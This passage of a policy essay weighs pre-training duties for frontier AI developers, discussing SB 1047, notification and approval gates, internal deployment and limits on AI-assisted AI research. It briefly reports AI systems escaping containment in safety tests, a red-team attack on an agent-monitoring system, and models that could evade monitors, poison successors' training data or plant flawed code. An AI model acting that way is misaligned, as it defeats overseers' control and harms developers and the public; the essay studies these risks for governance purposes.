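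When METR published this in January 2025, the danger from the models themselves was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The damage fell far short of a legal definition of catastrophe, but it happened before the models were released.

Damage inside a company can also spread from one model to the next. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, put exploitable flaws into code, or poison its successors' training data. They cite an exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Wiblin says in *Landmark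 new METR report* that the researcher had to imagine being an evil Claude trying to run without permission.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and who said that many staff no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common this view is or examine the tests. One response under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only, in which case a duty triggered by release would never apply to the most dangerous models. Anthropic's spokesperson seemed to accept the general point, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

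Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already cover catastrophic risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues reply that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what a developer should disclose about internal use.

Newsom's alternative was to regulate uses. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, similarly prefers to govern AI applications through each industry's existing laws. This is right for most everyday harms. A bank regulator knows more about unfair lending than an AI regulator does, and a model that does harm in lending may be harmless when it corrects spelling. But rules on uses wouldn't stop a thief who has the weights, and they don't cover a model that breaks out of a test, because that isn't an application in any industry. METR agrees that testing before release prevents many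 harms, such as criminals misusing a public model. The two kinds of rule deal with different dangers, so a government can have both.

However, the risk of harm before release does not by itself justify a duty that begins before training. When a training run starts, there is no model worth stealing or capable of escaping. A duty that began a week into the run would prevent nearly all the same harms, if the developer could put its safeguards in place within that week.

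### Safeguards that cannot wait

Some safeguards have to be in place before training starts. METR observes that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can end the danger from using a model by withdrawing it from the public or stopping internal use, but if it stops training, the weights still exist and someone can steal them. Secure storage therefore has to come first, and a sealed network takes far longer than a week to build. Developers also have to filter the training data and record its sources beforehand, because the model starts learning from the data at once.

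Other safeguards can be added after training begins, and recent events show that this works but interrupts training. After its own incidents with unreleased models, Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier to monitor the training environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August.

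If all 100,000 chips in the earlier example sat idle for two weeks, the halt would cost $67 million. If better monitoring at the outset cost $5 million, it would pay for itself if it had more than about a 7 percent chance of preventing such a halt. The real pauses presumably cost less per chip, because only some training stopped and the chips could do other work.

Nobody can reliably forecast a model's dangers before training, so a developer may spend its $5 million on monitoring for the wrong behaviour. Anthropic presumably designed a better classifier because it had seen how its models misbehaved.

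This is a good objection to making developers install every safeguard before training, but SB 1047 did not require that. It is a much weaker objection to requiring locks, logs and a way to stop the run, because these help against a wide range of dangers.

### What companies do unprompted

Nevo's point about weak incentives to pay for security also applies to other precautions. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Firstpost quoted Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Employees at several frontier companies told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

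On the other side, leading developers already do much of what SB 1047 would have required. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* acknowledged this in 2024, and the Assembly committee relied on it to argue that the duties were "not onerous". Anthropic later told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. No law required that delay, which is the kind of precaution a pre-training duty is meant to bring about.

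Anthropic's chief executive thinks good practices can spread without compulsion, through what he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

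This probably works for things a recruit can see, such as a published policy, but less well for a cluster's internal security or an untested shutdown mechanism, which outsiders rarely learn about until something goes wrong. In the same essay, Amodei also proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. In June Amodei had already written that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough".

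The bill's supporters were in an awkward position because the law would achieve little if the leading companies already took these precautions, and would cost them more if they did not. The best answer is that companies differ, as SaferAI's scores for their frameworks show, so a legal minimum would mainly affect companies with weak precautions and would stop those with stronger ones from relaxing them. But a California law can't impose that minimum on a rival in another country. The argument from racing therefore supports a federal law more than a state law, and an international agreement most of all.

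### Saying in advance what is enough

The last premise is the weakest. Even the Assembly committee, which strongly supported SB 1047, had doubts about the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that. The committee thought that models above the threshold might prove completely harmless, or that better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous.

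California legislators now seem more worried about the second possibility. On 7 December 2026, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired that committee, introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) to strengthen SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower the threshold to 10^25. Newsom was therefore right that a threshold covering only the very largest models could miss dangerous ones. The remedy is fairly simple because officials can update the number, although SB 1047's cost floor would have been an obstacle.

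Deciding what the duties should require is harder than setting the threshold. A law that names a particular encryption method will soon be out of date. A requirement of reasonable care can last for a century, but it gives a developer little guidance before training about which safeguards to buy. For a few duties, legislators can avoid this problem by requiring a result that anyone can check, such as a successful test of the stop mechanism within the month before the run. They can't do this when the duty is to provide enough security for a model whose capabilities are still unknown.

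Newsom wanted to wait for more evidence before regulating. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security's opposing view that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean acting too late. Two years later there is more evidence, and Newsom's own administration has shifted its position in response. Mowshowitz says that AB 1 and a companion bill, SB 27, implement the recommendations of a report the administration published in November 2026, and in places go further.

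### Startups, open models and competition

Campaigners for SB 1047 answered worries about startups by pointing to the $100 million threshold, which the vast majority of startups would never reach. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether similar exemptions, based on revenue, spare them from heavier compliance burdens.

A company that can afford the $167 million example run can surely afford to write a protocol. If preparing for the run costs $5 million, it adds 3 percent to the cost. The burden falls most heavily on newcomers, which have no safeguards to carry over from an earlier model, and this harms competition. But newcomers are also the companies most likely to start a very large run without adequate safeguards, so exempting them would undermine much of the duties' purpose.

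Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about the bill's duty of care over modified copies than about its duties before training, because a developer that secures its weights during training can still publish them afterwards.

National competitiveness is the most serious of these concerns. Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, though he does want the industry to slow down. How much a pre-training duty would slow the industry depends on what it requires. A company can write its protocol and test its shutdown mechanism while it waits for chips, without losing any time. But a duty to reach the highest level of security before training could delay a run by years. Moderate security probably helps a country stay ahead, since a foreign government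 that steals the weights gets the benefit of the run without having to train the model itself.

### Notification, assessment and approval

The power a government has before a training run starts could vary widely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests starting with notification, then moving to risk assessments and perhaps eventually approval as AI becomes more capable. The table also includes a newer proposal, which applies to the model that helps build the next one.

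| Gate | What the developer does | What the regulator must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Reports the planned run | Whether the report is accurate, and whether anyone is training without reporting |
| Risk assessment | Argues in writing that the run is acceptably safe | Whether the forecasts and safeguards are credible |
| Approval | Waits for permission | Whether the remaining risk is low enough, for a model nobody has tested |
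| Assessment before AI research | Tests an existing model before it helps build a successor | Whether the model is safe with access to training code, data and weights |

**Notification** requires the least of a regulator. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could report, including the training run's dates and planned compute, the kind of data, the cluster's location and security, the model's expected abilities, and who will test it and for how long. The company should already know all of this. With this information, evaluators could reserve staff for the weeks after training, and national cyber agencies could help protect the run.

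Belfield suggests comparing the figures with one another. The 100,000 chips in the example, at 400 trillion useful operations per second each, perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 35 days. If a company reported those chips and dates but only 3 × 10^25 operations, an official could use simple arithmetic to see that the work would take about a quarter of that time, and could ask how the company planned to use the chips for the rest.

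Notices don't reveal unreported runs. To detect them, Belfield (2024) proposes usage reports from large data centres, and describes a scheme that sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Companies also worry, legitimately, that competitors could use the dates and compute to estimate roughly when to expect a new model and what it cost. The simplest solution is to give the details to the government and publish less. The EU already requires notice of the compute, so most of the largest developers are used to reporting some of this information.

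**A risk assessment** is more demanding. The developer would submit a safety case for the run, with evidence about expected capabilities, security and testing plans. The regulator, or an outside assessor, would need staff who can tell a sensible forecast from one that only looks impressive. If the regulator can only comment, its mistakes do limited damage. The safety case would still be useful months later, when officials could compare the tests the developer promised with those it ran.

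**Approval** requires the regulator to decide whether the risk is low enough, and to forbid the run if it isn't satisfied. Belfield compares this with the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The comparison is imperfect, because an official can calculate where the pieces of a failed rocket might land but has no similar way to calculate what an untrained model will be able to do. Wrongly refusing a run would deprive the public of a useful model, and wrongly approving one could create what Newsom called a "false sense of security", because the run would have official approval.

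Delay would also be expensive, because leaving the 100,000 chips idle for 30 days while waiting for a decision would cost $144 million, nearly as much as the run. A developer could avoid most of that cost by applying before the chips arrive, but only if its plans didn't change. The number of applications should at least be manageable. Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and each of them only once or twice a year. His estimate is probably too low now, because there are more such companies and more of the training happens after the initial run.

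SB 1047 would have required more than notification, since the developer had to have its protocol and safeguards in place. But the state would have received the protocol without the power to withhold permission, so the bill fell well short of requiring approval. A government that wanted a stricter rule could require approval but base it only on a short readiness check, which does not require predicting what the model might do.

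### Models that help build their successors

Requiring an assessment before a model helps to build its successor has a big advantage over the other gates, because there is already a model to test before the successor's training begins. The regulator can run experiments to see whether that model evades its monitors or tampers with code. The results won't be fully reliable, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, but they are much better than a forecast.

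Lorica, who is generally sceptical of new AI rules, thinks this one is practical in principle. He asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it for research, since ordinary customers' use may never reveal the risks of giving the model access to training systems. Such a rule could also backfire, because a company with a model too dangerous to release would have to release it before its own researchers could use it.

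According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company while it was still in the later stages of development. An assessment done only on the finished model would have missed this use, so the rule would have to apply to checkpoints.

The greatest difficulty is defining what the rule covers. Many current proposals target "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica asks whether that includes a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. If the definition covers only AI research without any human involvement, a company can escape it by having someone approve a summary at the end, but a definition that covers any help from AI would include an assistant that fixes a typo in the training software.

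Charnock and colleagues have a more workable starting point. They define an internally deployed model by its "privileged tasks", which include AI research, generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining the main infrastructure. Unlike most earlier definitions, theirs includes models that the company also sells to the public. That is sensible, because giving customers access to a model doesn't make it safer to use for writing training code. But the list also includes safety research. This does no harm in the disclosure rule they designed it for, but if a ban on using unassessed models adopted the same list, it could stop researchers from using a new model to study how to make models safer.

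A gate could instead depend on what the model can change without a person's approval. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how much of the work on their training pipelines a human expert reviews, and how long their models run without human steering. A law could let an unassessed model suggest changes to training code but require an expert to review each change before it takes effect. Auditors could then check the logs.

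Human review also has limits. If AI agents propose 5,000 changes a day and each careful review takes 20 minutes, the company would need more than 200 people reviewing for eight hours a day. Under commercial pressure, some of them would start approving changes they had barely read.

Legislators are already proposing restrictions without a settled definition. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would delay the use of new models for AI research and cap the share of computing power spent on it, according to Mowshowitz. He endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year ago, for fear of poor implementation. The same package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The new session begins in earnest on 4 January, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027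 AI safety bills*. In Congress, Representative Ro Khanna has planned a ban with criminal penalties that would last until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a milder rule that would require companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A vague definition matters much less here than in Khanna's ban. A company that wrongly thinks the disclosure rule covers its coding assistant would file an unnecessary report, while an engineer who wrongly thinks the ban doesn't cover the assistant could be prosecuted.
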